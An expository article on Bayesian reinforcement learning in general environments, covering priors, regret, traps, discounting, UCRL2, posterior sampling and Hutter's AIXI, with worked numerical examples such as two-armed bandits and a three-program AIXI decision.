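# Bayesian reinforcement learning in general environments: AIXI, exploration, regret and priors over rewards

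## Agents, environments, priors and regret

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward in an initially unknown environment. A Bayesian reinforcement learner starts with a set of environments it might be in and a probability for each. It revises these probabilities after each new experience and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under its current probabilities.

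Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent sees everything relevant to its next decision and can recover from any mistake. A smaller body of work, known as general or universal reinforcement learning, drops both assumptions. Its central model is AIXI, a Bayesian agent with a prior over all computable environments, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. This work mostly ignores limits on computation, but the problem is hard even with unlimited computing power. Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, an introductory website on these agents, that chess and Go become trivial with enough computing power, because a program can search the game tree to the end. An agent that does not know the rules of its environment cannot do this. It has to act to find out what its actions do, and some of them may be ruinous.

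### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history before step t is the sequence of all earlier actions and percepts, h = a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), which supplies most of the definitions below, gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

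A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each next action a after the history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each next percept e after the history h and the action a. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any complete history when π acts in ν. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is in.

This set-up places the agent outside its environment, and the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this picture dualistic. It fits a chess program but fits a robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the world that the robot can damage or alter.

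### Kinds of environment

The simplest environment is the multi-armed bandit, which has no observations and gives a reward that depends only on the current action. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own fixed odds, and has to find the best one while paying for every pull. Even here the gambler must choose between exploiting the machine with the best record so far and exploring one with few trials.

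In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. The observation can therefore be called a "state". In backgammon, for example, a player who sees the board and the dice doesn't need to know how the pieces got there. Most Atari 2600 games, a common testing ground in the field, also count as MDPs if each observation consists of the last four frames of the screen.

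A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, also has a state that sums up the past, but the agent receives only a percept, which depends on the state and may leave much of it out. Acting well therefore takes memory. In Leike's example, a shopper at the supermarket cannot see what is missing from the kitchen at home and so has to remember the shopping list.

A general history-based environment has no such structure, and the next percept may depend on the whole history. Formally, this adds little to POMDPs, since the history itself can always be treated as the state, but there are then infinitely many states. Algorithms for MDPs typically learn by revisiting the same states, whereas a history keeps getting longer, so the agent never returns to one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this loss of the Markov property as one reason optimality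 and convergence are hard to prove for universal agents.

Environments can also be classified by which states the agent can return to. An MDP or POMDP is *ergodic* if every policy leads from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps. For example, a passenger who never gets off a circular bus line will pass every stop, whichever seat they choose. An environment is *weakly communicating*, in Leike's usage, if for any two states some policy leads from the one to the other. Every ergodic environment is weakly communicating, but some weakly communicating environments are not ergodic. In a town of two-way streets, for example, a driver can reach any address from any other, but can also circle the same block forever.

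The terms vary between authors. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) uses "communicating" for what Leike calls weakly communicating, and "weakly communicating" for a broader class that also allows states every policy eventually leaves for good. Designers of MDPs tend to include states that the agent can never enter. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives an example from the video game Breakout, where a wall with a hole in its middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of moves leads to it from the full wall.

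*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) assumes that the MDP is communicating because the agent can then always recover from a wrong action. The *diameter* of the MDP measures how long recovery can take. It is the expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that pair, maximized over all pairs of states. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) defines a communicating MDP as one whose diameter is finite.

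A *trap* is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer obtain the reward that was once available to it. A robot that drives off a cliff is in a trap, and it cannot learn from the mistake. A player who loses an Atari game is not in a trap, since the game restarts. Some inescapable situations are not traps either. Bartlett and Tewari describe a two-state MDP in which the agent can move from a state that gives a reward of slightly less than 1 per step to a state that gives a reward of 1, with no way back. The diameter is infinite because the agent cannot return, but the agent loses nothing by moving.

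### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

A sum of rewards over an unlimited future may be infinite, so the theory gives later rewards less weight. A discount function assigns to each time step k a weight γₖ ≥ 0 such that the weights have a finite sum. Let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … be the total weight from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

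where the expectation E runs over the futures that π and ν produce together after h. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1: a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, whatever the discount. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, every environment has an optimal policy, one that attains the highest possible value after every history. One can picture its computation as a tree that alternates between two operations, taking the maximum over the agent's next action and the average over the environment's next percept.

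The *effective horizon* is how far ahead such an agent needs to look. For a small number ε, it is the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies beyond the next k steps. Ignoring rewards beyond that point changes a policy's value by at most ε.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for a constant γ below 1. Then Γₜ = γᵗ/(1−γ), the ratio Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is γᵏ, and the effective horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so it takes 29 steps to cover 95% of the weight. For γ = 0.99, it takes 299 steps.

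With geometric discounting, this 95% horizon stays at 29 steps however long the agent has been running. Under some other discount functions, the agent looks further ahead as it ages. With weights γₖ = 1/k², the 95% horizon at step t is about 19t, and Leike also uses a function under which the horizon grows like the square root of t. The simplest choice is a finite horizon, with equal weight on the first m steps and none afterwards. The discount function determines whether the agent has any reason to give up reward now for knowledge that it can use only much later.

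### Prior, mixture and posterior

The agent does not know μ. A Bayesian agent has instead a class of candidate environments, finite or countably infinite, and a prior w that gives every candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with weights that sum to 1. From these it forms the mixture

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

where the sum runs over all ν in the class. The mixture is an environment in its own right. It gives the probability of the next percept for someone who holds the beliefs w and has seen the history so far.

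The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the update one step at a time. Each new percept e multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that ν gave to e divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. Suppose a slot machine pays out with probability 0.8 in one candidate environment and 0.2 in the other, and each candidate has prior weight ½. The mixture then gives a win probability 0.5. After one win, the first candidate has weight ½ × 0.8/0.5 = 0.8 and the second has 0.2, so the predicted probability of another win rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The weights after a whole history h are the posterior, w(ν | h). If a candidate gave probability zero to something that then happened, its weight drops to zero and stays there. The agent's own actions do not count as evidence,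 because the policy chooses them with the same probability under every candidate, and that probability cancels out.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

π\* = arg max over π of V(π, ξ, h).

Since expectations are linear, V(π, ξ, h) is the average of V(π, ν, h) over the candidates, with the posterior weights. The agent therefore prefers the policy that does best on average across the worlds it still considers possible. If an action would reveal which world the agent is in, and the agent could use that knowledge within its horizon, the value in ξ already includes the benefit, even if the action looks poor in itself. The formula therefore has no separate rule for exploration and doesn't need one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still defines AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ, and hence as Bayes-optimal for its prior.

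All of this assumes that the true environment μ belongs to the class (the "realizable case"). Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the candidates in the class, so an environment outside it can never gain weight. Leike regards the assumption as weak for a very large class, such as the class of all computable environments. It can be strong for a small class that a designer has picked by hand.

### Regret and Bayesian regret

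Value measures a policy from the inside, by the agent's own discount function. To compare agents one also wants an outside measure, and the usual one is regret. The regret of π in μ after m steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ over those m steps, minus the expected total reward of π:

Rₘ(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π, μ].

This definition does not discount rewards, and it compares the agent with a policy chosen by someone who knew μ from the start. Some regret is unavoidable, so what matters is how fast it grows. If it grows more slowly than m, the average regret per step, Rₘ/m, tends to zero, and in this sense the agent has learned the environment. In a bandit with k arms, the worst-case regret is of the order of √(km). Ignoring constants, for ten arms this is about 316 after 10,000 steps, or 0.03 per step, and it falls to 0.003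 per step after a million. For an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter d, no algorithm can guarantee a worst-case regret of lower order than √(SAdm). The diameter enters the bound because, after each mistake, the agent can lose reward for as long as it takes to get back.

Regret is a number for one environment, and an agent that does not know its environment needs a way to combine many such numbers. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, set out the two main options. One can take the maximum over the class, which gives the worst-case regret, or the average with the prior's weights, which gives the Bayesian regret:

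BRₘ(π, w) = Σ w(ν) · Rₘ(π, ν).

Bayesian regret and worst-case regret are closely related. Regret is never negative, so the regret in any single environment ν is at most BRₘ/w(ν). For a finite class, low Bayesian regret therefore implies low worst-case regret, up to a constant factor. In the other direction, O'Donoghue and colleagues recall Abraham Wald's classical 1950 result that reasonable solutions to the worst-case problem are solutions to the average-case problem for some especially unfavourable prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses this connection to derive worst-case bounds from Bayesian ones.

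### Heaven and hell

None of these measures helps if the first mistake cannot be undone. The standard example, which Leike takes from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, has two environments in which only the first action matters. In μ₁, action α leads to hell, where the reward is 0 at every step forever, and action β leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever. In μ₂, the two actions are swapped.

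An agent that starts with α has regret m after m steps in μ₁ and regret 0 in μ₂, and the reverse holds for an agent that starts with β. Every deterministic choice therefore has the largest possible regret in one of the two environments. Randomizing helps only a little, because an agent that takes α with probability q has regret qm in μ₁ and (1−q)m in μ₂, and the larger of these is at least m/2.

Now add a prior with weight p on μ₁ and 1−p on μ₂. The Bayesian regret is

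p · qm + (1−p) · (1−q)m.

This expression is linear in q, so its minimum is at either q = 1, where it equals pm, or q = 0, where it equals (1−p)m. The minimum Bayesian regret is therefore min(p, 1−p)·m. An agent that is 90% sure it is in μ₁ chooses β and expects to lose 100 units of reward over 1,000 steps and 1,000 units over 10,000. With greater confidence, the expected loss grows more slowly but is still linear in m. At p = ½ the minimum is m/2, which equals the lowest achievable worst-case regret, so the even prior is least favourable in Wald's sense.

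The agent learns without error throughout. After the first reward, its posterior puts all its weight on the true environment, but this knowledge is useless because the agent has no decisions left to make. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a problem in which the agent has the same kind of ignorance but the outcome is very different. One known action always gives a reward of 1, and one unknown action always gives the same reward, which is either +2 or −2 (outside the usual scale from 0 to 1). The agent can try the unknown action once and choose correctly from then on, so it loses at most 3 compared with the best policy, however long it runs.

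Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses almost the same pair of environments as Hutter and defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. Kosoy points out that most known guarantees either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes and do not count the mistakes of earlier episodes against the agent. Neither approach helps much in spacecraft operation or surgery, where some mistakes cannot be undone.

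The Bayes-optimal agent minimises Bayesian regret, provided that its horizon matches the one over which regret is measured. Bayesian regret is the average, over the prior, of the best attainable reward in each environment, minus the average reward of the agent's policy. The first average does not depend on the policy, so minimising regret means maximising the second, which by linearity is the policy's expected reward in ξ. A Bayes-optimal agent that gives equal weight to the first m steps and none to later ones therefore minimises Bayesian regret after m steps, in every class of environments and for every prior.

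With a different horizon the argument fails, even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and 0 afterwards, another gives 0.5 at every step, and the agent cannot switch paths after choosing. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the first path has value 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 and the second has value 0.5. The discounting agent therefore takes the first path, and its regret after m > 20 steps is 0.5m − 10.

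Even a matching horizon guarantees only the minimum regret, and the heaven-and-hell example shows that this minimum can be proportional to m. A better algorithm would not lower it, but a prior that happened to favour the true environment would reduce the slope, as would information received before the agent's first action. Otherwise, proving sublinear regret requires an assumption about the environment. Leike assumes recoverability, which means that as time passes, the agent must lose less and less of the attainable value by switching to the optimal policy late.

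## A Bayesian agent in a small unknown environment

In the heaven-and-hell example, the agent makes one decision and cannot use what it learns. Suppose instead that it chooses between two slot-machine arms at every step. The known arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability p to the first case. One pull of the unknown arm reveals which case holds. The agent discounts future rewards geometrically with constant γ.

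### When to try the unknown arm

If the agent never touches the unknown arm, its value is 0.5. If it pulls the arm once, then with probability p it finds a reward of 1 and stays there, which has value 1. With probability 1−p it receives 0 once and goes back to the known arm, which has value γ/2 as seen from the first step. The value of trying is therefore

p + (1−p) · γ/2,

and it exceeds 0.5 exactly when

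p > (1−γ)/(2−γ).

For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. For γ = 0.99 it is about 1%, and for an agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) it is 50%. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing from pulling the known arm and then faces the same choice with the same p. If trying is worth more than 0.5, delay only postpones the gain, and if it is worth less, the agent never tries.

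The same comparison splits into a loss and a gain. The first pull lowers expected immediate reward by (1−γ)(0.5−p). It raises expected later reward by γp/2, because with probability p the agent learns that it can get 1 instead of 0.5 on every later step. At p = 20% and γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.03 and the gain is 0.09, so the agent pulls.

Now suppose that the bad version of the arm is a trap, so that after one pull the reward is 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. The value of trying the arm falls to p · 1 + (1−p) · 0 = p, and the threshold rises to 50%. Patience makes the agent more willing to explore when it can go back, but here the discount constant drops out of the formula because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

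At p = 5% and γ = 0.9, the agent never pulls the arm in either version. If the arm is good, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever and never finds out, because all its experience comes from the other arm.

In the version without a trap, the agent avoids the arm because of discounting. Averaged over the prior, never trying the arm gives a regret of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step, while trying it once gives a one-time regret of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Never trying therefore has the higher total regret after 19 steps, and an agent that gave equal weight to m steps would try the arm whenever p > 1/(m+1). In the version with a trap, never trying still gives a regret of 0.025 per step, but trying gives 0.475 per step. The cautious agent therefore already has the lowest possible Bayesian regret over any horizon, and only a different prior would make it try the arm.

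### Beliefs as part of the state

The calculation was short because the agent's belief could take only three values, p before the first pull and 1 or 0 after it. The same method works for any MDP with unknown probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the general construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each state of this new MDP, often called a hyperstate, combines the state of the original MDP with the agent's history or, equivalently, its current posterior.

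When the agent acts in a hyperstate, the posterior gives the probability of each next state, and Bayes' rule then determines the next belief. The reward is the expected reward under the posterior. The agent therefore knows the transition probabilities and rewards of this new MDP, although it cannot tell which observation will come. The optimal policy for this MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, so the learning problem becomes a planning problem. In the terms used above, the Bayes-adaptive MDP is the mixture ξ, with the history condensed into a state and a belief.

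The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop that picks a product to show to each customer. The prior can include what the shop already knows, for instance that a customer who buys one product from a brand probably likes others from that brand.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, in such a plan, reducing uncertainty has value only through the future reward it makes possible. In the example without a trap, that value is the term γp/2. With the trap, the same information is worth nothing, as in the heaven-and-hell example.

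Even an agent that follows the optimal plan usually earns less than one that knew the MDP from the start. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) attributes the shortfall to the possibly suboptimal actions the agent takes to identify its environment.

### Why exact planning is intractable

In a finite MDP, the classic way to represent beliefs is a table of counts. For each state and action, the agent starts with a positive number for every possible next state (a Dirichlet prior) and adds 1 whenever it sees that transition. The predicted probability of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action. For example, if an agent starts with counts of 1 and 1 for two possible next states, then sees the first state three times and the second once, its counts become 4 and 2, and it gives the first state a probability of 2/3.

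Such a table is easy to update but hard to plan with. Each step adds to some count, so the agent never returns to a hyperstate, and the number of hyperstates it might reach grows exponentially with the horizon. An example in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* has 4ⁿ hyperstates after n steps, which is over a trillion at n = 20. In principle, one can work backwards from the last step, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that this is feasible only for short horizons. The update can also become intractable with priors less convenient than the Dirichlet, and *VariBAD* (2019) lists this as a separate obstacle.

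Bandits are an exception. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, contrast the intractable general problem with bandits, for which "Gittins indices" give an optimal strategy at moderate cost. The index of an arm is the fixed payment per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment forever and first pulling the arm, with the option of switching to the payment later. For the unknown arm without a trap, the index λ solves λ = p + (1−p)γλ, so

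λ = p / (1 − γ(1−p)).

At p = 5% and γ = 0.9 this is about 0.34, less than the 0.5 from the known arm. The agent can compute each arm's index separately and pull the arm with the highest one, because pulling one arm leaves the others unchanged. In an MDP, an action also moves the agent to another state, which changes what it can do next, so the problem no longer splits into separate parts. Duff and Barto use bandits as local approximations to an MDP, and Duff's doctoral thesis *Optimal learning* (2002) covers computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive MDPs at length.

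### Optimism: UCRL2

Since exact solutions are out of reach, much of the theory of finite MDPs studies simpler algorithms and asks how fast their regret grows. The standard reference point is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It has no prior. It works in episodes, each with four steps:

1. From its counts so far, the algorithm estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities of every state-action pair.
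2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given these estimates. After N visits to a pair, the plausible rewards lie within about 1/√N of the estimate and the plausible transition probabilities within about √(S/N).
3. It picks the plausible MDP with the highest attainable average reward and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows this policy until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, and then starts a new episode.

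If the optimistic guess is right, the agent earns the reward it predicted, and if it is wrong, the agent collects data that shrink the plausible set. UCRL2 would therefore try the unknown arm whatever p is, because a reward of 1 remains plausible until the agent tests the arm. It would also try the arm in the version with the trap.

Let S and A again be the numbers of states and actions, T the number of steps (m above) and D the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against T times the best long-run average reward, which differs from the best expected reward over T steps by at most the order of D. They prove that with probability at least 1−δ, from any starting state, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

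34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ)).

Apart from the logarithm, this bound is of order DS√(AT), so the regret per step tends to zero. But the constants are large. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T, the most the agent could lose, for about the first 530 million steps.

To bound the reward lost to a wrong estimate, the proof relies on the agent's ability to return. Let u(s) be the highest expected reward over some number of steps from state s in the optimistic MDP. No two states can differ in u by more than D. If they did, an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in at most D steps on average, miss at most D in reward on the way, and still expect more than the worse state's u, which is already the maximum. An error of √(S/N) in the transition probabilities therefore reduces reward by at most about D√(S/N). Over T visits spread across SA state-action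 pairs, the 1/√N terms sum to at most the order of √(SAT). Multiplying this by D√S gives DS√(AT).

If the environment has a trap, the argument fails at its first step. In the two-arm example, the gap in total reward between the starting state and the trap is at least 0.5 times the number of remaining steps, so it grows without limit. The diameter is infinite, so the bound is vacuous.

The diameter is also infinite if some states are unreachable, like the impossible Breakout screens mentioned above, and UCRL2 can then fail even without a trap. Jaksch and colleagues explain that it assumes a state it has never seen has the maximal reward and a small chance of being reached from any other state. Because it keeps assuming that chance exists, it fails to detect the optimal policy.

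### The lower bound and the best current rates

To prove the lower bound mentioned in the background, Jaksch and colleagues build a family of MDPs in which the better action is hard to find. Each MDP is made of blocks with two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Every action moves the agent from the first to the second with probability 4/D, except one action in one block, which has a slightly higher probability. About S/2 blocks are linked in a tree, so there are roughly SA/4 candidates for this action, and each trial of a candidate takes the agent about D/4 steps. For S and A of at least 10, and for large enough D and T, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some MDP of the family. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint by Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), raises the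 constant to 0.0200, and to as much as 0.0291 under stronger conditions on A, D and T.

This left a gap of a factor of √(DS) between the two bounds. Later work closed the gap and replaced D with the *span* of the optimal bias function, which is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under an optimal policy. The span is never larger than D and can be finite where D is infinite. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the span is the better measure because it reflects the reward lost while recovering from a bad state, whereas D counts the steps needed to recover.

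The best possible regret is √(H\*SAT) up to logarithms, where H\* is the span. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, trace how researchers reached this rate. Zhang and Ji first achieved it in 2019, but their algorithm was computationally intractable and had to know the span in advance. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* removed both restrictions in 2024, but its algorithm attains the optimal rate only once T exceeds H\*¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. For ten states, two actions and a span of 10, this is about 10⁵⁶ steps. Zamir and colleagues reduce the requirement to H\*²S³A, or 200,000 steps in the same example (ignoring constants and logarithms). They also prove that any algorithm that doesn't know the span must have a lower-order regret term of at least H\*²SA. In deterministic MDPs, their algorithm's regret barely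 grows with T.

These advances still require a structural assumption, such as that the MDP is communicating. Zamir and colleagues also study a measure that doesn't need one, the *γ-regret*, which compares the agent's reward at each step with the discounted optimal value of the state the agent is in. An agent that pulls the bad arm and falls into the trap has a γ-regret of 0.5 at the first step and none afterwards, because even the best policy earns 0 from inside the trap. Its ordinary regret grows by 0.5 at every step. A guarantee of low γ-regret therefore doesn't rule out falling into a trap permanently.

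### Posterior sampling

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse an algorithm that uses a prior but avoids planning over beliefs. Posterior sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson on comparing two samples, and is also called Thompson sampling, especially for bandits and general environments. The agent acts in episodes of τ steps, each starting in a state drawn from the same initial distribution. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP at random from its posterior and computes the optimal policy for that MDP. It follows this policy to the end of the episode, then updates the posterior. For any prior over MDPs with S states and A actions, the Bayesian regret after T steps is of order τS√(AT) up to logarithms.

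The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one. This difference depends on transitions and rewards along the path the agent takes, so the agent gathers data on the errors that cause its regret. The reset limits the loss from one wrong policy to τ, which serves the same purpose as D in the analysis of UCRL2.

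The two-arm example shows the effect of the reset. At p = 5%, until the agent learns whether the arm is good, it samples the good version, and so pulls the arm, in one episode out of twenty on average. If the arm is good, the agent loses τ/2 in each of the 19 episodes that pass on average before the first pull. If the arm is bad, the agent loses τ/2 once. Averaged over the prior, the total loss is 0.05 × 9.5τ + 0.95 × 0.5τ = 0.95τ, however many episodes follow. The loss is the same with or without the trap, because the reset takes the agent out of the trap.

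Osband and colleagues also compared posterior sampling with UCRL2 in RiverSwim, a standard test with six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps with a reset every 20 steps, total regret was about 69 for posterior sampling and 1,260 for UCRL2. Without resets, the figures were 106 and 3,640. RiverSwim is a mild test of learning without resets because the swimmer can always get back to any part of the river.

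The best current bound for the unmodified algorithm comes from a September 2026 preprint, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026), which proves a Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K) for K episodes of H steps, again up to logarithms and for every prior. With τ = H and T = HK, this equals τ√(SAT), which improves on the 2013 bound by a factor of √S. Earlier proofs of this rate required special priors, such as independent Dirichlet priors for each state and action. If the transition probabilities may change from one stage of the episode to the next, no algorithm can achieve a better rate under the least favourable prior. If they stay the same, the best possible rate is √(SAH²K), which is lower by a factor of √H.

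All these episodic bounds depend on the restart. Suppose the agent in the trap version samples again every τ steps but nothing ever returns it to the two arms. It will eventually sample the good version and pull the arm. This traps it with probability 95%, so in the long run its Bayesian regret grows by 0.475 per step. The Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the arm, and its regret grows by 0.025 per step.

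## AIXI: a Bayesian agent with a prior over all computable environments

If an agent has a prior over ten-state MDPs and its next percept depends on something it saw a thousand steps ago, the true environment probably lies outside the class. AIXI uses a far larger class, which contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives each program a weight that depends only on its length. Hutter worked out the theory in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The name joins "AI" to ξ (xi), the symbol for the weighted mixture of these environments.

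### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A *universal* Turing machine U can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable program, which is a string of bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and then halt. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because the program has to contain the flips.

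K depends on U, but switching to another universal machine changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. No program computes K, so one can only approximate it from above, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Suppose that U reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. The flips spell out a given program q of length ℓ(q) with probability 2^(−ℓ(q)). The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output then begins with x:

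M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over the programs q that make U print a string beginning with x. (A longer string of flips that merely continues such a program does not count again.) A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight, which builds in Ockham's preference for simple explanations. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, in line with Epicurus' advice to discard no explanation that is consistent with the observations. Leike notes that M is also a mixture in the sense used so far, with the weight of each candidate ν proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

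A counting argument shows how fast such a prior learns to predict. Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of bits. Then M gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less, the probability of the stretch so far at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times. Always predicting the more probable bit therefore leads to at most 100 mistakes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) cites a similar result of Solomonoff's for random sequences. If μ is the true distribution, the squared errors in the predicted probability of the next bit, summed over the infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant, which is about 35 for K(μ) = 100.

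All of this requires a computable source. Leike considers the requirement mild, since current physical theories are computable and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of computable environments. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point to a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues, in which agents are part of the environment and can reason about others like themselves.

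### The equation

To make an agent out of the predictor, Hutter lets the programs read actions. U receives a program q and the actions a₁, a₂, … and must print each percept before it reads the next action, so that no percept depends on later actions. In Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the simplest version of AIXI, for an agent that lives for m steps, fits on one line. In the notation used here it is

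aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · W,

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. W is the total weight of the programs that print exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. The first t−1 actions and percepts have already happened, so programs that contradict them contribute nothing to W. For deterministic programs, Bayes' rule only eliminates those that contradict the history.

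Random environments need no separate treatment. Suppose the environment flips n fair coins. The programs include 2ⁿ that share the same instructions and differ only in a list of n outcomes stored at the end. These have equal weight, and each flip eliminates half of those that remain, so together they predict heads with probability ½ every time.

The bracket contains the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The maxima and sums are written in the order in which actions and percepts will occur. The last sum averages over the final percept, and the maximum before it picks the final action, which can depend on everything the agent will have seen by then. The same two operations are repeated for each earlier step, back to the present, where the arg max at the left returns the action itself. Dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn the weights into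 posterior probabilities, but this total is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Discounting multiplies each reward in the bracket by its weight γₖ, and the resulting policy is Bayes-optimal for the universal prior. Hutter describes AIXI as parameter-free apart from the horizon, but it also depends on U, and a bad choice of U can change its behaviour drastically.

### One decision with three programs

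Suppose the agent acts for three steps, has two actions α and β, and receives percepts that consist only of a reward, and that U has only three programs. Let u = 2^(−12) be the smallest weight.

| Program | Length | Weight | Reward for α | Reward for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 10 bits | 4u | 0.5 | 0 |
| q₂ | 11 bits | 2u | 0.5 | 1 |
| q₃ | 12 bits | u | 0.5 | 0 the first time, 1 afterwards |

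If the agent starts with α, all three programs print 0.5 and keep their weights. The best continuation is to take α twice more, for a total reward of 1.5 under every program. This gives 7u × 1.5 = 10.5u. (Switching to β at the second step would give 10u.)

If the agent starts with β, the percept carries a reward of either 1 or 0. After a reward of 1, only q₂ remains, and the agent takes β to the end for a total of 3, which contributes 2u × 3 = 6u. After a reward of 0, q₁ and q₃ remain with a joint weight of 5u. Taking α for the last two steps then yields 1 in both cases and contributes 5u, whereas trying β again would contribute only 4u, so the maximum is 5u. The sum over the two percepts is 11u.

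AIXI therefore starts with β, even though β has the lower expected immediate reward (2/7 against 0.5 for α). With a lifetime of two steps, it would start with α (7u against 6.5u), because it would have too little time to use what it learned.

The example also shows why the order of maxima and sums matters. An agent that had to fix all three actions in advance could get at most 10.5u, by taking α throughout. An agent that knew the program from the start would get 14u. AIXI gets 11u, which is 3u less than the informed agent. Dividing this difference by the total weight 7u gives AIXI's Bayesian regret, about 0.43.

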